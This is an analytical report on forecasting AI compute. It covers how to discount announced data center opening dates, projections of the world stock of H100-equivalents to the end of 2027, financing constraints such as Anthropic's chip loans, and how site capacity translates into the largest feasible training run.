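
### Discounting an announced date

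These records are enough to make a rough estimate of the opening date from what is visible at the site, adjust it for the builder, and compare it with the date the company announced.

The forecaster first has to establish how much capacity an announced date covers. Companies often announce a campus's final size together with the opening date of its first building. Some public estimates had Cloudburst's whole 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, opening in 2026, although the company had promised only 50 MW for that year.

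The next step is to find the latest stage that images or filings confirm and then add the time that comparable buildings have taken from that stage onward.

| Latest confirmed stage | Time to operation | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement only | No date before 2028 | Where SemiAnalysis places such projects |
| Land clearing or foundations | 16–24 months | 16 months from clearing for Abilene's first building, 22 from foundations for New Carlisle's first 16, and a two-year assumption for Fairwater Wisconsin |
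| Roof finished | 6–10 months | The New Carlisle, Abilene and Prometheus buildings above |
| Cooling and power equipment in place | 4–7 months | 4 months at Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, almost 7 at Fairwater Wisconsin |

A forecast can use the middle of the range for a builder that has finished a similar site, and the slow end plus three months for a newcomer. This adjustment is an assumption, loosely based on Nebius and Core Scientific, whose public targets slipped by three months to more than six.

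The next step is to check the power supply separately, because a finished building can't open without electricity. If the power will arrive after the building is finished, the power date replaces the construction date. Analysts can disagree widely about when power will arrive. For Oracle's New Mexico campus, Epoch AI projects 1,750 MW by 2028, whereas SemiAnalysis doesn't expect any power until 2029.

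The final estimate is the later of this result and the announced date. SynMax's test supports this rule, since nearly all the capacity with impossibly early announced dates was late, compared with only about a tenth of the capacity whose dates left ample time.

**Shackelford County, Texas.** The plan is for ten buildings with a total of 1.4 GW, due in the second half of 2026. The dates below rest on three assumptions: the buildings are equal in size, the developer is experienced, and each building takes 20 months, the middle of the range. If clearing for the first building began in August 2025, when Epoch's record of the site starts, the first 140 MW would open in April 2027. The buildings on the other five cleared plots would open in December 2027 if their 20 months start in April 2026, the date of the images. The last four would open in August 2028 if work on them starts at the end of 2026.

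Taking the announcement at face value gives 1,400 MW at the end of 2026. The procedure gives 0 MW for that date and 840 MW for the end of 2027. SynMax also thought 2027 was realistic for the first building, and Epoch's June edition put its opening at January 1, 2027. If the site was still waiting for a grid connection when Texas stopped approving connections in August, all of these dates should be at least four months later.

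**Cloudburst, San Marcos.** The company first announced its 50 MW for the third quarter of 2026. It broke ground in November 2025, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found that it still had no shell in June 2026. Because Cloudburst is a newcomer, the procedure allows 24 months from groundbreaking plus the assumed three months, which gives February 2028. That may be too late, since Vineland, another newcomer's project, took about 20 months from land clearing, and the same pace here would give July 2027. But Vineland's shell went up unusually fast, and Cloudburst hadn't begun its own after seven months. Late 2027 is a reasonable estimate for the 50 MW. The remaining 1,150 MW has no date yet.

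**Meta Hyperion, Louisiana.** Epoch dates the first phase to January 2028, based on a Meta blog post. The first two buildings had roofs by April 2026, and the middle of the range from roof to completion is eight months, so they could be ready in December 2026. Epoch expects new power stations for a 1.8 GW load to be in service that same month. Construction is therefore about a year ahead of the announced date, and the procedure leaves January 2028 unchanged. Some buildings could well start operating in 2027, but power could delay them, as it did at Meta's Prometheus site, where tents stood finished for months before their gas plants were ready. Meta has only announced the expansion to 5 GW, so the extra capacity gets no date.

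## Projecting the compute stock forward

A forecaster who has dates for the known sites can project the compute stock by adding up the sites' capacities. This works well for the next year or so, and for a developer whose campuses are all known. It is a poor way to estimate the world total in 2029, because builders haven't yet cleared the land for many of the data centers that will be running by then.

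Two other methods forecast further ahead. The first is to extend the past growth rate, which automatically includes unknown sites but can't predict a slowdown. The second is to estimate how many chips and how much power and money will be available, and use whichever allows the least growth. This method can predict a slowdown, but each estimate is itself a forecast.

### Growth rates and the years behind them

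The growth rate for leading supercomputers below comes from Pilz and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity of all Nvidia chips | 2.3 times | 10 months | Since 2019 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 3.3 times | 7 months | Since 2022 |
| The same | 2.5 times | 9 months | Since 2024 |
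| Capacity of the leading AI supercomputer | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2019 to 2025 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data center | 3.3 times | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| IT power of the largest AI data center | 2.3 times | 10 months | Since mid-2024 |

The world figure depends heavily on whether the period includes 2023. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year then, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its estimate of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1, includes that surge. The newer estimate, published in October 2026, covers a period that starts after the surge and is 2.5 times a year. Over two years, sales would grow almost 11-fold at the higher rate and just over 6-fold at the lower one.

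The lower rate is the better guide to 2027, since nothing suggests another surge like the one in 2023. Epoch sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which hadn't yet appeared in the company's sales when Epoch made the estimate.

The trends for the largest data center rest on few observations. Epoch says its capacity trend uses ten records, but its table lists nine. The power trend uses six, and two of those are expansions of New Carlisle that exceeded its own earlier record. To test how sensitive the trends are to data errors, Epoch randomly altered the dates and sizes and fitted the trends again. The refitted growth rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year for capacity and from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year for power.

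Some of the records have also turned out to be wrong. Meta's Prometheus site appears twice in the capacity list, but Epoch later corrected the site's May 2026 capacity to below New Carlisle's, so Prometheus never held the record. Removing it and adding Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100e in June raises the growth rate from 3.3x to about 3.7x per year. A trend that changes this much after a few corrections is a weak basis for a forecast several years ahead.

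### Power and speed per watt

A site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by the speed it gets from each watt, so the growth rates multiply too:

Growth in capacity = growth in power × growth in speed per watt

3.3 = 2.3 × 1.43

Epoch fitted the capacity and power trends separately, and the 1.43 is simply what makes them agree. The record sites themselves give a rough check:

| Site | Date | H100e per MW of IT power |
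| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Papillion | August 2024 | 340 |
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 720 |
| New Carlisle | March 2026 | 760 |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 1,160 |

Speed per watt grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from Papillion to Colossus 2, but by only 1.3 a year from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, even though Colossus 1 came just a month after Papillion. The rates differ because Papillion ran older Google chips, while Colossus 1 had H100s. The figure of 1.43 is plausible because it lies between the two results, but speed per watt rises in jumps as new chips arrive, so growth in any particular year may not be close to 43%.

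Pilz and colleagues' data for 2019 to 2025 show slower growth in efficiency. The capacity of leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their power by a factor of 2.0, so speed per watt grew by a factor of 1.25. The growth in capacity came from the number of chips and the speed per chip, which each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

Most of the growth in both datasets comes from using more power, so a slowdown in power would have a large effect on computing capacity. Epoch AI's list of future sites may show such a slowdown. The three sites that Epoch expects to break the power record in 2028 each have about half the power that the trend predicts. When Epoch fitted a line with a bend to the past and projected records, power grew only 1.5× a year after the bend. If speed per watt kept growing 1.43× a year, the largest site's capacity would grow 2.1× a year instead of 3.3×. Epoch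 calls this at most weak evidence of a slowdown, because it rests on only five projected records, whose power and dates are uncertain.

### The world total at the end of 2027

The three methods give very different answers for the end of 2027. The figures below are for working chips and assume a deployment lag of one quarter.

About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, including about 13.3 million that year. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, they will reach 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, bringing the total to 137 million. Chips sold in the last quarter of 2027, about 28 million H100e, wouldn't be in use yet, which leaves 108 million working at the end of 2027. If sales instead grow by a factor of 3.3 each year, the same calculation gives 155 million.

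**Adding up dated sites.** Epoch's site table from around June 2026 has 56 sites, not counting the test copy of Google Omaha. Adding up each site's latest milestone dated no later than December 31, 2027 gives 21 million H100e. Moving the cutoff one day later raises the sum to 27 million, because Meta's Hyperion campus, Stargate UAE and two smaller sites have milestones dated January 1, 2028. Those dates probably mean "around the start of the year".

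The sum needs scaling up for sites that Epoch hasn't found. The 56 sites held about 35% of the world's working capacity in mid-2026. If that share stayed the same, the world total would be 61 million, or 78 million with the January milestones. The sum also counts all planned capacity from its scheduled date, although many of those dates will slip.

**Finding the tightest limit.** This method starts from an estimate of the stock at the end of 2026. The total had reached about 31 million H100e by the middle of the year. Nvidia then sold about 5 million in a single quarter, and shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Allowing for other makers and some growth, sales in the second half of 2026 were probably about 17 million. That makes 28 million for the whole year and a total of 48 million. The limits for 2027 are then:

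- Chips. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75% in the coming fiscal year, and Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If other makers keep pace, sales in 2027 are 28 million × 1.75 × 1.3, or 64 million H100e. The working stock at the end of the year is 91 million.
- Power. Roughly 16 million H100e started working in the year to mid-2026, which took about 15 GW of IT power at an assumed 1,050 H100e per megawatt. If yearly additions of power grow 1.5 times a year, as in Epoch's bent line, another 38 GW arrives by the end of 2027. At 1,600 H100e per megawatt for newer chips, that adds 60 million to the 25 million working in mid-2026, for a total of 85 million.
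- Money. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts expected about $730 billion of AI capital spending in 2026, and that they expected annual spending at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027. If the 2026 figure is 70% higher than in 2025, spending in 2027 comes to about $960 billion, or 32% more than in 2026. With the same 30% improvement in chips, sales are 48 million H100e and the working stock is 82 million.

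| Method | Working H100e at the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| Sales trend since 2022 | 155 million |
| Sales trend since 2024 | 108 million |
| Chip limit | 91 million |
| Power limit | 85 million |
| Money limit | 82 million |
| Dated sites, scaled up for missing sites | 61 million |
| Dated sites only | 21 million |

Money is the tightest limit here, but by too small a margin to be meaningful. The spending forecast may well be too low, because in January analysts expected only $485 billion for 2026 and they raised that by half within six months. The power limit depends even more on its assumptions. If power additions grew 2.3 times a year, as in the power record since 2024, the power limit would be about 130 million, too high to be a constraint.

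The site total falls short for a different reason. It counts sites with no dated capacity as zero, including five of OpenAI's Stargate sites in the June table (Lordstown, Michigan, Milam, New Mexico and Wisconsin), and it omits sites that weren't yet listed. In SynMax's test, which covered only the next nine months, unlisted projects supplied about half of the new capacity. A list of known sites will miss most of the projects that haven't started in a forecast two or three years ahead, and scaling up the total by today's coverage doesn't correct for them.

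Even the list of the very largest sites is incomplete for the end of 2027. Epoch's trend implies that one site will have about 5 million H100e by then, but the largest sites Epoch can date to before then are Google's Goodnight campus, at 2 million, and the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, whose planned final size Epoch has cut to 2.3 million. Hyperion would have 3.7 million in January 2028.

A reasonable central estimate for the end of 2027 is 90 million working H100e, though a total as low as 60 million or as high as 130 million wouldn't be surprising. The lower part of that range would require problems with construction or financing, and the upper part would require sales to grow slightly faster than they have since 2024.

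### Whether the money will run out

For years the largest cloud companies paid for data centers out of the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while operating cash flow grew 23% a year. If these trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Changing the start of the cash-flow trend moves that date by no more than a quarter either way.

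Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending had already overtaken cash flow by the second quarter of 2026. On Epoch's trends, Oracle's spending had already passed its cash flow, and Amazon's was doing so in mid-2026. Alphabet's would follow in early 2027, Meta's in the third quarter of 2027, and Microsoft's in the third quarter of 2028. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) fell to $1.2 billion over the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

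All five companies can keep building after their free cash flow runs out, because they are profitable and can spend savings, borrow or sell shares. FactSet (2026) finds that they are increasingly turning to debt, new equity and large leases. But the growth of their spending will then depend more on what lenders and investors think of AI than it does now, and less on how well advertising and cloud services are doing.

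Anthropic is a useful test of what lenders will accept because it promised to spend far more than it had. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the plan. Lenders committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

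The larger part pays for more than 1 GW of Google TPUs. A company set up for this one transaction borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, who can claim the chips if it stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from selling TPUs, has agreed to cover much of the lenders' losses in that case, up to a reported $29 billion. The loan has three parts:

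| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The other part, about $15.2 billion, pays for data centers at five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

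Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The evidence supports this for Anthropic in 2026, but Broadcom backed all but 13% of the chip loan. The B lenders, who provided that 13%, wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. Epoch treats this difference as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support because the B lenders are also the last to be repaid. The deal is stronger evidence that lenders trust Broadcom and Google than that they trust Anthropic.

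Broadcom and its partners, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, describe the chip loan as the start of a much larger program of more than 20 GW through 2028. The debt for Anthropic's chips and buildings works out to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the $50 billion that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has given as an upper estimate, according to The Information. At $45 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost $900 billion. Repaying the chip loans alone over five years would take about $138 billion a year before interest. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI (2026). They can afford the program if their revenue keeps growing at even a fraction of that pace, but if it stalls, lenders would probably finance far less than 20 GW.

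Contrary to Epoch, The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck in the AI build-out. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and have no large older business to pay for them. Both views can be right, because companies without Anthropic's growth or a guarantor like Broadcom find it harder to borrow.

The price per gigawatt also allows a check on the money limit for 2027. At 1,600 H100e per megawatt, 48 million H100e need 30 GW, which would cost about $1.35 trillion. The five hyperscalers' expected $960 billion is 71% of that, the same as their share of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The estimate therefore holds only if other buyers, such as the companies that buy chips for Anthropic, can raise almost $400 billion in one year.

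### When the leading developers run out of room

OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's. A developer can keep that up for a while by taking a larger share of the total, but not forever. In May 2026, Epoch AI illustrated the problem with OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose they have 20% of the world's working capacity, a little more than Epoch's own estimate for the end of 2025. If they grow four times a year and the world grows three times, their share after *t* years is:

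Share = 20% × (4/3)^t

If we start from the end of 2025, the share of the world's working AI chips that the two companies need would double to 40% around the middle of 2028 and pass 80% in late 2030. It would reach 100% in August 2031.

Slower world growth brings these dates much closer, and so does counting all five of the leading developers, which had about 38% between them at the end of 2025:

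| Developers | World growth per year | Share reaches 80% | Share reaches 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 times | October 2030 | August 2031 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.5 times | December 2028 | June 2029 |
| Five leading developers | 3 times | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| Five leading developers | 2.5 times | August 2027 | January 2028 |

The last row is an extrapolation rather than a realistic forecast. Much of the world's capacity is committed under long contracts or runs lucrative recommendation systems, and Google and Meta won't move all of it to their AI labs within a year. The five developers' growth would slow well before their share reached 80%. The row does show that if the world's stock keeps growing only 2.5-fold a year, the five developers can't all quadruple their capacity again in both 2026 and 2027.

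OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it has 12 GW at the end of that year, the figure Epoch uses as an example, its power would grow 2.5 times a year. With speed per watt improving 1.4 times a year, its capacity would grow 3.5 times a year and reach about 21 million H100e. That would be about 23% of a world total of 90 million, up from 11% at the end of 2025. The plan is possible, but it would leave much less room for Anthropic, Google and others to grow as fast.

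Nvidia and TSMC are expanding largely because of contracts with the leading developers, so as the developers' share of the world's capacity rises, their own growth raises the world's growth rate. This could delay the dates in the table, but only for as long as someone can pay. If quadrupling the leading developers' capacity means quadrupling the world's, and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, spending has to triple every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of gross world product and concludes that growth like this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy.

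Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's computing capacity, their own capacity can still grow as fast as the world's. Even if spending stopped rising, the chips bought each year would add to the stock for several years.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Three well-known forecasts are old enough to compare with what has happened, although none of them has reached its target date.

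In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW of power in June 2030 if their trend continued. Power doubles every year in that trend, which puts the leading system at about 0.56 GW in June 2026. Colossus 2, the largest site, had roughly 1.3 GW of facility power that month, more than a year ahead of the projection. The lead may shrink by May 2028, when the trend reaches 2.1 GW and Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to have about 2.7 GW. Reaching 9 GW by June 2030 from 2.7 GW would take growth of about 1.8 times a year.

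The period used to fit the trend matters even more for computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues projected 2 × 10²² FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or about 20 million H100e, for June 2030. Extending Epoch's trend since August 2024 gives more than 90 million for the same month. Neither trend is reliable over four years, but the lower figure is far more credible, because the higher one would put as much capacity on one site as the whole world is likely to have at the end of 2027.

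The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in the same month, covered the world total. It predicted growth from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, or about 2.3 times a year. That path implies about 28 million in mid-2026. Epoch's figures are 31 million sold and about 25 million working, so the forecast was close on either measure. Its 100 million for the end of 2027 is also near the estimates above. It predicted that the largest developers would each have 15 to 20% of the total, slightly less than OpenAI would have if it reached 12 GW.

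Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, used the method of limits and took 1 to 5 GW as a plausible range for a single campus by 2030. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 reached the bottom of that range in 2026, and Meta's plans for Hyperion would reach the top. For chips, the study estimated that about 100 million H100e could be available for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If the world has 90 million H100e at the end of 2027 and the stock then only doubles each year, it will reach 720 million at the end of 2030, and training would need about a seventh of the stock to use 100 million. If the stock grew 1.5 times a year, training would need a third, which is a lot. The study's central estimate still looks attainable, but its range is so wide that it would be hard to prove wrong.

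So far these forecasts of totals and record sizes have been about right or too low, even though Epoch's dates for individual sites were mostly too early. But the forecasts of totals were made when the hyperscalers could pay for most of their construction out of cash flow, so the forecasts' accuracy so far is little help in judging how fast the stock will grow on borrowed money.

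## From capacity to the largest possible training run

Capacity forecasts matter for AI progress partly because they limit how large a training run a developer could carry out. The limit is a single multiplication:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds

Take a site with 1 million H100e that runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 30% utilization. With the H100's peak 8-bit speed:

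1,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8,640,000 = 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A run of 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use about ten times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which it still listed as the largest known run in July 2026. Sites large enough for such a run now exist, since Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 passed a million H100e in June 2026. But 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP is a ceiling, because reaching it would require one developer to use every chip on the site for a single run from the first day to the last, which developers have strong reasons not to do.

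### How far the ceiling moves

| Change to the example | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| 60 days | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
| 180 days | 9.2 × 10²⁷ | 18 |
| 15% utilization | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 |
| 35% utilization | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 12 |
| 16-bit numbers | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 |
| Half the site | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 |
| Half the site, 16-bit numbers, 20% utilization | 0.85 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 |
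| 180 days, 35% utilization | 10.8 × 10²⁷ | 22 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 13, although neither rests on unusual assumptions. An analyst who knows a site's capacity exactly can still misestimate the size of the training run by that much.

The number format is one of the harder inputs to determine because developers rarely disclose it. Epoch understands that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers. When Denain and Wu estimated the cost of MiniMax's and Z.ai's models, they assumed 16-bit numbers unless the developer had stated otherwise, and counted only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, as 8-bit. Without the format, a FLOP total isn't enough to work out how much hardware a run used. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has had about 200,000 H100e since February 2025. If xAI trained Grok 4 there at 30% utilization, the run could have taken the whole site for 100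 days with 16-bit numbers, or half of it for the same time with 8-bit numbers.

Duration looks like the easiest input to increase, but a developer whose capacity is growing quickly gains little from a very long run. Suppose its capacity quadruples every year, as OpenAI's has, and a run can use only the chips available on the day it starts. If the finishing date is fixed, a run of *T* years starts with 4^(−T) of the capacity that the developer will have at the end, so its total is proportional to:

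T × 4^(−T)

The run's total computation is largest when its length T is 1 / ln 4 years, or just under nine months (0.72 years). For a longer run, the developer would get more computation by waiting and starting with more chips. A run of the ideal length gives only 42% more computation than a 100-day run that ends on the same day, and the developer has to settle the model's design more than five months earlier. Adding chips partway through would favor longer runs, while expected improvements in training methods would favor shorter ones.

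Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. At 30% utilization and with 16-bit numbers, that comes to between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If its capacity grew steadily, it had about 200,000 in mid-2024, so training GPT-4.5 used between a fifth and a half of its chips. The same share of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would support a 100-day run of 1.8 to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at 30% utilization and with 8-bit numbers. That is a more sensible range for OpenAI's largest practical run in early 2026 than the 8.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP it could reach by using every chip.

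### Customers and experiments

Developers use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic divided their compute. It measures the split by spending, except for OpenAI in 2025, where it uses Epoch AI's rough split based on reported figures.

| Developer and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
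| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents that journalists saw, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024. Using the unadjusted $1 billion would lower the research and training share only from 74% to 69%.

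For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relied on reports of $4.1 billion spent on training and a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. The 2026 figures are firmer because they start from Anthropic's prospectus, though Tom's Hardware had to estimate part of how the spending was divided. At most 27% of the compute bill went to serving paying customers and 7% to free use. The remaining 66% includes employees' use of Claude, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of it was training.

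OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose from at least 52% in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later, even though its revenue grew 14-fold. Forecasters therefore have no common trend to extrapolate.

Taking chips away from customers for a long training run would be expensive. Anthropic says demand exceeds its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and brought in $16.3 billion in revenue, almost $7 for each dollar spent.

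The final run also competes with other research for computing capacity. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs for the models in Epoch's 2024 estimate. Using the geometric means of Epoch's low and high estimates for chips, days and price, its run cost about $390 million. The other runs were much smaller. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumes that turning such models into OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o-series, took an additional 1% to 30% of their original training compute.

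Final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending that year, but probably a higher share of the operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently because jobs fail, researchers debug them, and machines sit idle between runs. If experiments achieved half the utilization of final runs, final runs would account for 18% of the operations.

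AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading developer in its scenario will use about 20% of its compute for training runs, 35% for experiments and another 20% for generating synthetic data. This is consistent with the spending records, which show that most research compute goes to work other than the largest run.

A developer can also divide its training compute among several models. The million-H100e site in the example could train about 50 models of 10²⁶ FLOP in the time one run at the ceiling takes. Epoch AI, extrapolating from models whose compute it can estimate, expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

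### GPT-5 and the turn to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest sign that a developer with more chips may still choose a smaller training run. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's.

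A shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation. At 30% utilization and with 8-bit numbers, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 195,000 H100e for 100 days. That was half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, but only about a quarter by mid-2025 if its capacity grew steadily. OpenAI could have devoted that many chips to a run by then, though its other work would have suffered considerably.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for them. Developers train a model in two main stages. They first pre-train it to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then post-train it to improve at particular kinds of work. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made extra post-training much more valuable. These techniques use reinforcement learning, in which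 the developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely.

In Epoch's illustration, a hypothetical developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate because Epoch had little data and the effect depends on the test.

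The obvious next step would have been to apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that OpenAI did not have enough time, experimental compute or suitable training problems to do this, and was under pressure from Anthropic's better coding models. Serving costs may also have mattered. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4o, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's page *GPT 4.5*.

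OpenAI's overall research effort kept growing even as its final training run shrank with GPT-5. Epoch estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Inferring the change in OpenAI's capacity from the change in run size, or the reverse, would have given the wrong direction.

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so Epoch's comparison is an inference. The definition of training compute is also debatable. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, some of the compute used on the large model arguably belongs in the smaller one's total. Counting it could narrow or reverse the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5.

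Reinforcement learning reduces the largest possible training run because much of the work is inference, which achieves lower utilization than pre-training. In their main text, Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% for pre-training. Their appendix gives 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning, which shows how uncertain the figure is. At 5%, the million-H100e site would perform only 0.85 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

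A FLOP total therefore understates how long reinforcement learning occupies the chips. If the site spent 50 days on pre-training at 30% utilization and 50 days on reinforcement learning at 5%, the total would be 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would take half of the 100 days but contribute a seventh of the operations. For the same reason, GPT-5's run may have been closer to GPT-4.5's in chip-hours than in FLOP.

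Epoch expected the decline to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months at that rate. Any further increase would then require a much larger run overall. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

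### Failures and half-finished sites

Machines break more often during a long run as the number of chips grows. If each chip caused one interruption every five years on average, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 26 minutes, and a run on a million chips every 2.6 minutes. Developers regularly save a copy of the model so that they can resume from it, but if reloading took ten minutes, the million-chip run would make almost no progress. Such a run needs spare machines and software that can keep working when some chips fail. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, named fault tolerance as what he would want for the next tenfold increase in scale, according to the excerpts in *GPT 4.5*.

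An analyst needs to deduct time lost to failures only if utilization was measured while everything was working. A figure averaged over the entire run already includes that lost time.

New sites also reach their full size gradually. In its June 2026 edition, Epoch AI put Stargate Abilene at about 250,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and 510,000 in late May 2026, with 1 million expected in November. A 100-day run that started in late May on all the chips then available would have reached 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, half the ceiling for the finished site. An analyst should use the capacity available throughout the run, not the capacity on the day it ends.

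Some sites also have more than one user. The same edition lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Fairwater Atlanta. If Colossus 2's three users had equal shares of its 1.1 million H100e, each could complete a run of about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. New Carlisle is a better candidate for a single very large run because Anthropic is its only listed user.

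### Training across several sites

The capacity of one site isn't a hard limit if a developer can spread a training run over several. OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Tootoonchian explained that no single cluster had enough compute available, so "we had to go to multicluster training". He didn't say in that remark how far apart the clusters were, which matters because two clusters on one campus are much easier to connect than two in different states.

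In the simplest method, each site has a complete copy of the model. At each training step, the sites process different data and each calculates a change to the parameters. They then exchange these changes, average them, and apply the average to every copy.

The amount of data depends mainly on the size of the model. As an illustration, take a model with 2 trillion parameters, two sites, and one exchange every 30 seconds:

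1. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the proposed changes come to 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits.
2. Sending them over the full 30 seconds requires about 1.1 terabits per second in each direction.
3. If the chips have to wait for the exchange and the developer allows only two seconds for it, the link needs 16 terabits per second.

A single pair of modern optical fibers can carry tens of terabits per second, so connecting two sites with enough bandwidth is possible but expensive. New Carlisle is about 1,100 km from Amazon's sites in Mississippi, and light covers that distance in fiber in about 5 milliseconds, a negligible delay in a 30-second step. But chips that work together on a single calculation exchange data far more often, so they have to be at the same site.

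Synchronization is the harder requirement. Every site has to finish its share of a step before the next step can begin, so the slowest site limits the speed of the whole run, and a failure at one site can stop them all. Exchanging updates only once every 100 steps would reduce the required bandwidth from 1.1 terabits per second to 11 gigabits per second. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

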